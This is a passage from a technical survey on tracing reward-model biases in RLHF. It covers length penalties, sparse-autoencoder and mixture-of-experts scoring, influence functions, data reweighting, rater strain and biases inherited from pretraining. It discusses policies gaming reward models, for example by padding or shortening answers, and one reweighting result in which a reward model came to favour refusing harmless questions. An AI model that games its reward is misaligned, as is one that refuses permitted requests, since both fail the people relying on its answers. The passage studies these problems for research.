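An analyst would get the same result by entering length first, which credits length with all the variance the two sources share. The variances of the parts now add up to the total, 1.21 + 0.64 = 1.85, but only because the training penalty assigns the shared variance to length.

The developer then keeps q − 0.6L, which has a correlation of 0.80 with true quality. The original score, with its bias towards length, had a correlation of 0.96, so the cleaned score is a worse guide to quality on ordinary answers. It would be better only if the original bonus for length had been more than about 2.1 points per unit instead of 0.5.

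A policy could no longer gain by padding its answers, because each extra unit of length would lower its score by 0.6 points. But it could gain by shortening them, even if each unit of length removed lowered quality by up to 0.6 units. Developers want a score that padding doesn't affect, which is different from a score that is uncorrelated with length. The ideal score, q, meets the first condition but has a correlation of 0.6 with length.

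The designers reply that the drop in accuracy is insignificant given how much of the correlation disappeared and how often the raters chose longer answers. This is reasonable, because part of the drop may come from the model no longer reproducing the raters' bias. With the first penalty alone, overall accuracy did not fall. When average answer lengths were similar, eight college students in a small study also preferred answers from policies trained on the quality head to answers from policies trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty.

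The accuracy figures also suggest that the quality head's rankings still depended on length. The raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. Combined with that rate, the accuracy figures imply that the standard reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and the quality head in about 73%.

A likely explanation is that the penalty measures correlation across answers to different prompts. The network can cancel that correlation by lowering its scores for all answers to prompts that usually get long answers, which doesn't change how answers to the same prompt compare. If that happened, full independence within each prompt would cause a drop larger than 0.9 points. ArmoRM's correction has the same weakness, since it removes the correlation across a whole dataset.

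Measuring how much true quality a decorrelated score loses would require pairs in which careful judges had established that the longer answer was better because it was more complete. The figures for the quality head don't measure this loss, and neither does the apparent overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models.

### Scoring through sparse features

Ratings are expensive, and a length head deals only with length. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes a design called SARM that needs neither ratings nor a list of unwanted cues. Its designers first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would describe whole sentences and not single words. They then discarded the later layers and attached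 a scoring head directly to the features:

r = z_1·w_1 + z_2·w_2 + …,

where z_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its learned weight. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation, this gives 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once. Finally, they trained the head and the layers below the autoencoder on 80,000 preference pairs, with the autoencoder's encoder frozen.

The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Replacing the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the pretrained features helped accuracy. In another test, adjusting the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of good answers to safety prompts and barely changed those of other answers.

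GPT-4o named each feature based on texts that activated it. It named one feature with a positive weight "ethical considerations". The texts that activated this feature include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email and a stock closing line that invites further questions. The feature may respond partly to politeness, in which case its positive weight would reward a habit that a policy can easily copy.

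The features can also change meaning when the encoder is frozen, because the layers below it are still being trained, at that stage only to predict preferences. If length helps predict preferences, those layers can learn to activate a positively weighted feature more strongly for longer answers. The features' contributions would still add up exactly to the score, but that feature would now partly measure length.

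### Edited pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* changes the reward model's training data and keeps its structure the same. Its method, CROME, adds two kinds of edited examples to the original preference pairs. In causal pairs, the edit improves or worsens one attribute that should matter, such as accuracy, and the label favours the better version. In neutral pairs, the versions differ only in attributes that should not matter, and the label is a tie.

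One way to create a neutral pair is to attach two answers to an unrelated question. An elegant recipe for bread and a clumsy one are equally useless to someone asking about taxes, so the reward model should score them equally. A tie can enter the Bradley–Terry loss as half a vote for each answer:

−½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d),

where d is the difference between the scores. This loss is 0.69 when d is zero and 1.13 when one answer leads by 2 points.

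These pairs supply the conflicting data that ordinary preferences lack, such as an answer that adds a fact without adding words. The approach needs no penalty on correlation, so the reward model can still favour long answers when they contain more information. It therefore seems better suited to length than a decorrelated head.

However, this approach requires someone to decide which attributes should matter, and a rewriter may change more than the attribute in question. If every improvement in accuracy also makes the prose smoother, the reward model learns to reward smooth prose, and the labels seem to support doing so. What the model learns from ties on unrelated questions may not carry over to relevant ones, since a network could learn to ignore style when an answer is off-topic and still reward it everywhere else. The model also outputs a single number with no named parts, so an analyst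 has to edit answers to test whether the sources are separate.

### Dividing the hidden state

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate relevant from irrelevant information without naming any cue in advance. Their model, CausalRM, converts the final activations into two shorter lists, a "causal" part with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part with 512. The scoring head reads only the causal part. Training combines several goals:

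- The causal part should predict raters' choices.
- The two parts together should contain enough information to reconstruct the original activations.
- A second head, the adversary, tries to predict raters' choices from the non-causal part, and the network learns to make it fail.
- A KL penalty on each part limits how much information it can hold.

On test data similar to the training data, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.1% on maths and from 70.6% to 72.3% on dialogue, compared with a standard reward model. On other datasets, it rose by 2.6 points on both maths and dialogue. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred maths solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for the full method and 0.14 for a version with a single part.

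They also planted a false cue in the training data by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7. This tests robustness to a stock opening more than to sycophancy, since an answer can begin this way without agreeing with the user.

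It is not clear why the method works, because its training objective pushes the phrase into the causal part, which determines the score. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, raters had preferred that answer 94% of the time. The causal part therefore fits the raters' choices better if it encodes the phrase, and the adversary removes the phrase from the non-causal part. The objective separates information that predicts preferences from information that does not, and a spurious feature by definition predicts them.

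The KL penalties that limit information may explain some of the results. Removing both lowered accuracy on the test with the planted phrase by 24.6 points, while removing the adversary lowered it by 3.3. But removing only the penalty on the causal part lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, while removing only the penalty on the non-causal part, which the scoring head never uses, lowered it by 6.7. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the causal part is not guaranteed to contain the true causes of people's preferences. They note that finding those causes generally requires stronger assumptions or further evidence, such as interventions or data from several environments.

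### What an expert receives and what it prefers

A mixture-of-experts reward model has several scoring heads, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. ArmoRM has such a router, called a gate, but its experts are named from the start. When experts learn from preference pairs alone, an analyst has to work out afterwards what each one does. An earlier method described each expert by the prompts on which its routing weight was highest. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, argue that this shows which prompts an expert receives but not how it scores the answers. An expert that handles legal questions might give higher scores to answers that cite statutes, or to short answers.

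They propose choosing examples by contribution contrast. For expert k and a pair of answers, this is

routing weight of k × (k's score for the preferred answer − k's score for the rejected one).

The contrasts of all the experts add up to the difference between the two final scores. An expert with a weight of 0.3 and a score gap of 2 contributes 0.6, more than the 0.09 from an expert with a weight of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1. For each expert, a language model reads the ten pairs with the largest contrasts, in either direction, and describes what they have in common. One expert trained on Reddit data favours "blunt, sardonic humor", a preference that might not be apparent from a list of its prompts.

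Wang, Mu and colleagues trained 20 experts on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model, with extra penalties that encourage each pair to depend on few experts and the experts to differ. They then compared three ways of choosing examples from the same Reddit model:

| Examples chosen by | Expert agrees with the whole model | Removing the expert reverses the choice | Expert agrees with the raters |
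|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% |
| Size of the expert's score gap | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% |
| Contribution contrast | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% |

The first column favours contribution contrast almost by construction, because an expert that contributes a large share of a difference usually agrees with its sign. In a version without the extra penalties, agreement reached 99.8% because the experts had become nearly identical. The middle column is a better test of influence, and the three methods hardly differ on it. Even on the examples chosen to represent an expert, removing that expert changed the outcome only about one time in 12.

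In a separate test, Wang, Mu and colleagues checked the descriptions on new examples. A language model judged whether each example fitted a description, and they calculated the rank correlation between these judgments and the signal the description was supposed to explain. They included SARM and the features of Movva and colleagues, and used a second dataset called 700K.

| Method | Correlation, 700K | Correlation, Reddit | Reward accuracy, 700K | Reward accuracy, Reddit |
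|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.06 | 0.16 | 75.7% | 62.7% |
| Features of Movva and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.23 | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| Experts described by routing weight | 0.26 | 0.34 | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Experts described by contribution contrast | 0.36 | 0.42 | 83.6% | 68.6% |

Contribution contrast did best, though with slightly lower accuracy, and five human annotators also rated its descriptions highest. But a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of an expert's behaviour unexplained, and three of the 20 experts trained on 700K received the same description, exact adherence to output-format constraints. SARM's results are weaker evidence, because they come from a single training run and each method's descriptions were tested against a different signal. They do suggest that a feature can have a fixed weight and a plausible name that poorly predicts when the feature will be active.

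### What the sum guarantees

In ArmoRM, *ODIN*'s full score, SARM and the mixture-of-experts models, the parts add up to the score for every answer, including answers unlike any in the training data. An analyst can therefore report what each part contributed without an unexplained remainder or a rule for dividing credit. A developer can also remove a part and know exactly how every score will change.

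The parts can add up to the reward model's score without each one measuring what it is labeled as measuring. When parts vary together, preference data alone can't determine how to divide the credit between them, so the labels are only as reliable as whatever else is used to divide it. *ODIN* uses a penalty that assigns all the shared credit to length. ArmoRM uses ratings, and if annotators rated confident answers as more truthful, the truthfulness head will reward confidence.

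Parts that add up exactly to the score also don't show how the network computes them. In Nadaf's small patching test on ArmoRM, the components' shares were almost unrelated to their effects. The sum can't confirm that a part is labeled correctly either, but a developer can test the label by editing answers. The truthfulness label passes this test if correcting a factual error raises that part and rewriting the same answer in a more confident tone does not.

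## Tracing scores to training data and the starting model

If a reward model's truthfulness score rises when an answer merely sounds more confident, the cause may be the preference pairs, the people who labelled them, or the pretrained network that developers started from. The most direct test is to change one of these, retrain, and compare the scores. Retraining once for every pair in a large dataset would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the result instead.

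### The influence of one pair

Training looks for weights θ that minimise L(θ), the average loss over n pairs. To find the influence of a pair z, give it a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε·l(z), where l(z) is the loss on that pair. At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

∇L(θ) + ε∇l(z) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight. As ε rises from zero, the weights must move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε gives H·(dθ/dε) + ∇l(z) = 0, so the weights move at the rate

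dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇l(z).

H is the Hessian of the training loss, a table of second derivatives that records how each slope changes as each weight changes. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a separate validation set, L_val, gives the effect on that loss:

influence of z = −∇L_val · H⁻¹∇l(z).

A positive influence means that extra weight on z would raise the validation loss, so the pair is harmful by that standard. Removing the pair corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the validation loss is −1/n times the influence.

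The gradient ∇l(z) describes how training on the pair changes the weights. For the Bradley–Terry loss, it equals −(1 − p) times the gradient of the score gap, where p is the probability the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. The factor 1 − p is about 0.05 if the preferred answer leads by 3 points and about 0.95 if it trails by 3. Other things being equal, a pair that contradicts the reward model's ranking by this margin therefore has about 20 times the influence of one that agrees with it, which is why influence can help find wrong labels.

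H⁻¹ determines how far that push moves the weights. A single pair can move them a long way in a direction that few other pairs constrain, but it makes little difference where many pairs do and the loss curves steeply. In the earlier dataset where extra words always came with an extra fact, moving credit from words to facts leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and H has no inverse. Analysts avoid this by adding a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of H. But if the dataset then gained one pair with extra words and no extra fact, that pair's estimated influence would depend heavily on the size of the constant.

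### Approximating the inverse

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique lowest point, which is rarely true of a large network. A more immediate problem is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every trainable weight. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Even so, each gradient had 42 million numbers, so H would have had almost two quadrillion entries.

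Their approximation, DataInf, inverts a simple matrix for each training pair and averages the inverses. The result can differ a lot from the inverse of the average matrix. If half the pairs have a curvature of 1 in some direction and half have a curvature of 9, the average is 5 and its inverse is 0.2, but the average of the two inverses is 0.56. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the error may grow with the size of the model, and that computing exact values for comparison takes too much computation for a network this large.

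The influence calculation needs only dot products between gradients. Compression shrinks each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving these products. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. Once the compressed gradients exist, investigating a different bias takes little compute because it requires new gradients only for the new validation pairs.

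### Finding biased labels

To test the method, Min and colleagues planted biased labels in samples of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one sample to favour the longer answer, and 4.17% in another to favour the answer that two language models rated as more sycophantic.

Each bias had its own validation set. The Concise set had 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was the shorter one, and the Less Sycophantic set had 171 pairs in which it was the less sycophantic one. A training pair that teaches the reward model to favour longer answers tends to raise the loss on the Concise set, so its influence is positive.

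Influence distinguished the reversed pairs from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Detectors based on the reward model's confidence, or on distances between its activations, reached about 0.6. At the same rate of false alarms, influence also caught more reversed pairs than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which picked the more helpful answer. Its lead for length was 5.3% over GPT-4o and 25.6% over Gemini, and its lead for sycophancy was 14.8% over GPT-4o and 11.9% over Gemini.

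These baselines leave out a simple rule for length, flagging every pair whose preferred answer is the longer one. By construction, this rule catches every reversed pair. In the validation data the preferred answer was longer 57% of the time, and if the training data were similar, the rule would have an AUC of about 0.7. That is better than the reported baselines, so influence probably has a smaller advantage for length than it appears to. There is no equally simple rule for sycophancy, so the AUC of 0.71 there is the more useful result, even though it is lower.

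Even an AUC of 0.80 produces many false alarms when biased pairs are rare. If the influence values of reversed and other pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half the reversed pairs would also flag about 12% of the others. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged pairs would then be reversed.

The method also found mistakes in the original labels. Min and colleagues took the 100 pairs that most increased the loss on the Concise set, along with 100 random pairs, and had people check them:

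| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The 13% error rate among random pairs is far below the 39% of HH-RLHF labels that Cleanlab flagged as suspect. Some of the difference may come from ties, where neither label is wrong.

### What the validation set decides

Influence measures how much a training pair harms the reward model's performance on a particular validation set. The Concise set contains only pairs in which the shorter answer won, so training the model to favour short answers tends to lower the loss on that set, even if the model also learns to prefer short answers that are worse. A correctly labelled pair with a long, excellent preferred answer can therefore appear harmful, which may explain why 38 of the 100 pairs ranked most harmful had correct labels. Many of the same pairs would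 probably appear helpful if the validation set contained only pairs in which the longer answer won.

The validation set can be small, but it has to resemble the training data. Min and colleagues found that 50 pairs were enough to detect the planted biases accurately. When they took the validation set from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62.

The analyst also has to choose which training stage to examine. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, adapted influence functions to the separate losses of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and direct preference optimisation. They found that RLHF on general preference data raised models' rate of agreement with stereotypes from below 0.4 to above 0.8. Most of the increase came from fine-tuning on the preferred answers, before the reward model was used, so calculating influence on the reward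 model's loss alone would have missed the main cause.

### Removing harmful pairs

One use of influence is to remove the most harmful pairs and retrain. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tried this with about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They also used LoRA, which left about 1.2 million trainable weights. Instead of DataInf, they used the conjugate gradient method, which solves (H + λI)x = ∇L_val for the vector x step by step, where λ is the damping, without building H⁻¹. Each step needs only the product of H with a vector, which can be calculated without storing H.

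Fein and Aranguiz-Dias averaged each pair's influence over 100 validation pairs, removed the worst pairs, and retrained from the original checkpoint. Removing 10% of the data worked best, raising accuracy by 1.5% over training on all the data, but they say this gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is about 3 percentage points. Pruning by influence beat random pruning at 10% and matched the full dataset's accuracy with 15% less data.

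They also tested gradient similarity, which ignores curvature by treating H as the identity matrix. It was no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs but better than influence at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs that it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence ranked as most helpful reduced it only to about 56%.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters for recognising harmful pairs but not helpful ones. The evidence is thin. They report that the two methods largely agreed on which pairs were worst, which is hard to reconcile with only one of them finding harmful pairs. To save computation, they also removed the posts being summarised, so the reward model could not check the summaries for accuracy. Some labels that looked like noise may have reflected differences in accuracy.

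### Susceptibilities

A network can usually fit its training data about equally well with many slightly different settings of its weights. A susceptibility uses the variation among these settings in place of H⁻¹. The analyst adds random noise to further training to sample settings close to the trained one, and records each setting's loss on a training pair z and on a set of test pairs. The susceptibility is

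χ = −Cov(φ, l(z) − L),

where φ is the test loss, L is the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled settings.

If settings with an unusually low loss on z tend to have a high test loss, the covariance is negative and χ is positive. In that case, giving z more weight should raise the test loss, because it favours the settings that fit z well. If the loss near the trained weights were shaped like a simple bowl, the sampled weights would vary most in the directions where the bowl is shallow, and χ would be approximately proportional to the influence of z.

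Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, use susceptibilities in reverse. They first choose how they want several test losses to change, then calculate the smallest changes to the training pairs' weights that should produce those changes. The new weight of pair j is

ρ_j = 1 + α·s_j,

where s_j is the calculated change and α sets the overall strength. A pair that should have no effect on the target keeps a weight of 1.

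Their test losses came from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the two styles match in Normal ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones. A reward model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard, so the researchers aimed to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss.

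### Retraining on the reweighted pairs

Wang and colleagues started with a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B language model and trained on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset. They calculated new weights for two targets and retrained. The broad target used three losses, one each for Easy, Normal and Hard. The detailed target used 15, one for each difficulty level in each of five domains. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

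| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Broad target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Detailed target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the broad target, the gain on Hard almost equaled the loss on Easy, and accuracy on Normal hardly changed. A weaker preference for style would produce this pattern if the reward model became no better at judging content. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat questions, but only from 29.1% to 29.4% on code.

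The broad target had a serious side effect on RM-Bench's harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the correct response is to answer and the incorrect one is to refuse. Accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining raised accuracy on the Easy questions to 83.0%, while the overall gain on Hard was still 14.6 points. The reduced weights of these pairs therefore caused about two thirds of the lost accuracy on Easy.

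Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The formula is accurate only for small changes in weight, but these changes were large enough that it would predict shifts in the losses about as big as the losses themselves, so its estimates were useful for direction but not reliable for size. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets, so neither is a fully independent test.

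### Reweighting compared with discarding

Discarding a pair sets its weight to 0, while patterning can set any weight, including a negative one. Wang and colleagues implemented negative weights by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, which they did for 5.3% of the pairs with the broad target and 18.1% with the detailed one. Unlike discarding, patterning can therefore teach the reward model the opposite of what a rater chose. This makes it more powerful but also riskier, because many of the reversed labels were presumably correct. Patterning reversed the labels of 27% of the 2,112 pairs with short refusals, and in nearly all of these pairs the user's request was harmless and the rater had good reason to prefer the full answer.

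The study does not directly compare its weights with discarding the same pairs, so the benefit of the finer weights remains uncertain. One run with weights based only on the difference in length between the two answers raised Hard accuracy by 30.0 points but lowered Easy by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. Patterning was therefore more selective than a length penalty, although the researchers did not tune the length-based weights.

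Collecting and filtering far more data can raise scores much more than reweighting does. Skywork-V2's developers selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, and one of their 8-billion-parameter models scores 86.5% on Hard. Reweighting reached 56.6% without any new pairs. Reweighting seems most useful when a developer cannot afford to collect more data, or wants to know which existing pairs cause a particular problem.

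### Why the effects of single pairs do not add up

An analyst can estimate what a group of pairs contributes by adding their individual influences or susceptibilities. The sum is correct for small changes in weight, because the formulas describe a slope, and slopes add. It can be badly wrong for removing the pairs entirely, which is a larger change.

Take a reward model with a single weight b, the bonus it gives for flattery. The training data contain two identical pairs in which the flattering answer won, and training adds a small penalty of 0.005b² to stop the bonus from growing without limit. With k copies of the pair, training minimises

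k·log(1 + e^(−b)) + 0.005b².

Solving this for two, one and no copies gives:

| Copies in the training data | Bonus b | Predicted chance that the flattering answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.91 | 98% |
| 1 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Removing either copy lowers the bonus by only 0.55, because the model can still learn almost the same thing from the other. Removing both lowers it by 3.91. The influence formula also underestimates this combined effect, predicting a drop of 0.40 for each copy and 0.81 for both, about a fifth of the actual drop.

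Opposing pairs produce the reverse pattern, in which removing one pair can have a large effect even though removing both has none. If one pair rewards flattery and another penalises it equally, the bonus for flattery is zero. Removing the penalising pair raises it to 3.36, removing the rewarding pair lowers it to −3.36, and removing both leaves it at zero.

If a reward model learns to prefer confident answers from thousands of pairs, each pair may have almost no influence even though together they cause the entire bias. Finding no influential pair therefore doesn't rule out the dataset as the source. Similarly, if the ten most influential pairs account for an estimated 2% of a bias, the other 98% may still come from the rest of the dataset.

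Shapley values would make the shares add up to the total. In the flattery example, whichever copy is added first contributes 3.36 and the second contributes 0.55, so each copy's share is the average, 1.96. But adding eight more copies would change the bonus only moderately and cut each copy's share to about a tenth of the total. A pair's share would then mostly reflect how many similar pairs the dataset contains, which is the same problem duplicate features cause.

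To trace a bias, it is usually better to test similar pairs as a group. The analyst can remove or reweight all the pairs that might contribute to the bias, then retrain. Restoring the 2,112 short-refusal pairs was a test of this kind, and so was the reversal of up to 1,000 refusal labels by Movva and colleagues. The result still depends on what else remains in the data. If a developer removes every pair from one source and the bias persists, that source may still have been sufficient to cause it, because another source could be producing the same bias.

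### Raters as a source

Similar pairs often come from the same people or the same working conditions, so an analyst may want to attribute a bias to raters instead of individual labels. Min and colleagues simulated a simple case with an expert, Alice, and a less skilled rater, Bob. Both used the same four ratings of each answer (correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) but weighted them differently. For example, Alice gave verbosity a negative weight and Bob a positive one.

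In a simulation, Bob labelled 8,218 training pairs and Alice labelled 432 validation pairs. The researchers calculated the influence of Bob's labels, meaning whether each one helped or hurt the reward model's predictions of Alice's choices. They then adjusted Bob's weights using the ratings that distinguished the helpful labels from the harmful ones. Bob's agreement with Alice started at about 73% and rose by 15.8%. Using distances between activations instead of influence made their agreement worse. The simulation assumes that both raters perceive each answer identically and differ only in priorities, which is rarely true of real people.

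A rater's judgments may also change over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to audit for effects of stress, fatigue and repeated exposure to distressing material. It suggests that raters under sustained strain might come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises their probability of choosing a particular answer by δ, the overall probability of that choice rises from p to p + fδ.

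Suppose that raters would normally split evenly, but 20% of the labels come from raters under strain, whose probability of choosing the more supportive answer is 15 percentage points higher. The overall probability then rises from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits this probability exactly will raise the supportive answer's relative score by

log(0.53/0.47) − log(0.50/0.50) = 0.12.

With β set to 0.02, as in the earlier example of a slightly overrated answer, even this small change would make the optimal policy's odds of giving the supportive answer rather than the other about 400 times higher. The effect also depends on the starting probability. A rise from 0.95 to 0.98 is also 3 percentage points, but it would change the score difference by 0.95.

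Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the shift, and shared conditions also make it harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for clustered samples, in which n raters whose judgments have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. A workforce of 1,000 divided into groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would be equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. The standard error on an even split would then be about 7 percentage points, more than twice the shift in the example.

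All these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements showing that strain changes preference labels. Testing whether it does requires records that public datasets seldom include, such as who labelled each pair, when, and what they had seen beforehand. Even with those records, a change in a rater's choices after an hour of distressing prompts might come from the prompts rather than the rater's state. A developer could separate the two by assigning prompts in random order and showing some pairs both early and late in a session.

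### What the starting model contributes

Even perfect labels would leave some of a reward model's preferences undetermined, and these can then depend on the starting model. In the words-and-facts dataset, each training step changes the weights of the two features by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A network that starts with weights of 0.4 for words and 0 for facts ends with 1.2 and 0.8, while one that starts with 0 and 0.4 ends with 0.8 and 1.2. Both networks give the combination 2 points, so more data of the same kind would not make their weights more similar.

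In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists had classified as relating to agency, such as "freedom" and "success", or to communion, such as "love" and "family".

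The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, both differences reversed, as they should if they reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both groups therefore favoured communion at the top of the list, but the Llama-based models favoured it less.

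### The link to the original language models

To trace the difference further back, Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that the original language models gave to the same words. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern in both their instruction-tuned and pretrained-only versions, so neither instruction tuning nor reward-model training is needed to explain its origin.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward, much as Beigi and colleagues did for a policy before and after training. The reward for each word is proportional to log(p2/p1), plus a constant, where p1 and p2 are the two models' probabilities for that word. This raw ratio gives extreme values to words that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a million, for example, the log ratio is 6.9, although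 the difference would never be visible in practice. They therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

adjusted reward = ½(p1 + p2) × log(p2/p1).

With Gemma 2 2B as model 1 and Llama 3.2 3B as model 2, "Freedom" had the highest adjusted reward among more than 85,000 tokens. Only a Markdown formatting symbol scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally widened with model size, so using larger models is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

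### How much preference data reduces the difference

Publicly available reward models differ in their training data and methods as well as their starting models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the one-word test on each copy.

When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The Gemma-based model came to score some agency words higher and some communion words lower, while the Llama-based model did the opposite. The ranks stabilised about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained at the end.

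They then trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the final gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the data made little difference. This suggests that the datasets contain only a little information about these values, which is plausible because few people rate answers on whether they favour freedom or love.

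Training on 100,000 pairs does not always close the gap. In a further test with reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, the gap between Qwen and either of the others remained after that many pairs. A pair of Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included an extra term that preserves the language model's ability to generate text. This term may also have preserved the model's preferences, but Christian and colleagues did not test that explanation.

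One-word answers are an unusual test, and a small difference in how reward models rank "love" and "freedom" may not matter much in a long answer about tax law. We also can't tell from this difference which reward model is wrong without a standard of true reward.

The effect of changing the training data can also depend on the starting model. Wang and colleagues reused the training-data weights they had calculated for Gemma 2 9B to train reward models from other language models. With the broad target, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. An estimate of how much bias a dataset causes may therefore not apply to a reward model from another family.

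A developer can look for inherited biases by training two different starting models on the same data and comparing the resulting reward models' scores. This comparison reveals only biases that differ between the two models. If both starting models learned from web text in which confident writers are usually right, both reward models may score confident answers higher to the same degree, and the comparison would then miss that bias.

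## Removing an identified source and then optimising a policy

If an analyst concludes that a reward model overrates long answers, the strictest test is to subtract the effect of length from the score, optimise a policy against what remains, and see whether the policy hacks the reward less. The attribution can be right even if hacking doesn't decrease, because removing one source can change how the policy responds to the others.

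### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues looked for biases in five reward models, including three from Skywork-V2. To test for length bias, they had a language model write three solutions to each GSM8K problem: a concise correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a correct one padded to almost three times the length. Padding the correct solution significantly changed how often it outscored the incorrect one in all five models.

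All five reward models gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with this phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Other biases favoured answers that agreed with the user, appeared in certain positions, or matched the writing styles of particular language models.

To remove the length bias, they averaged the final activations of the padded correct solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. This gives a direction p, which they then removed from the activations h of every answer:

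h_new = h − (p·h)p.

With a linear scoring head, this lowers an answer's score by (w·p)(p·h), where w is the head's weights. If w·p is 0.5, and p·h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, the long answer loses 1.5 points and the short one 0.5.

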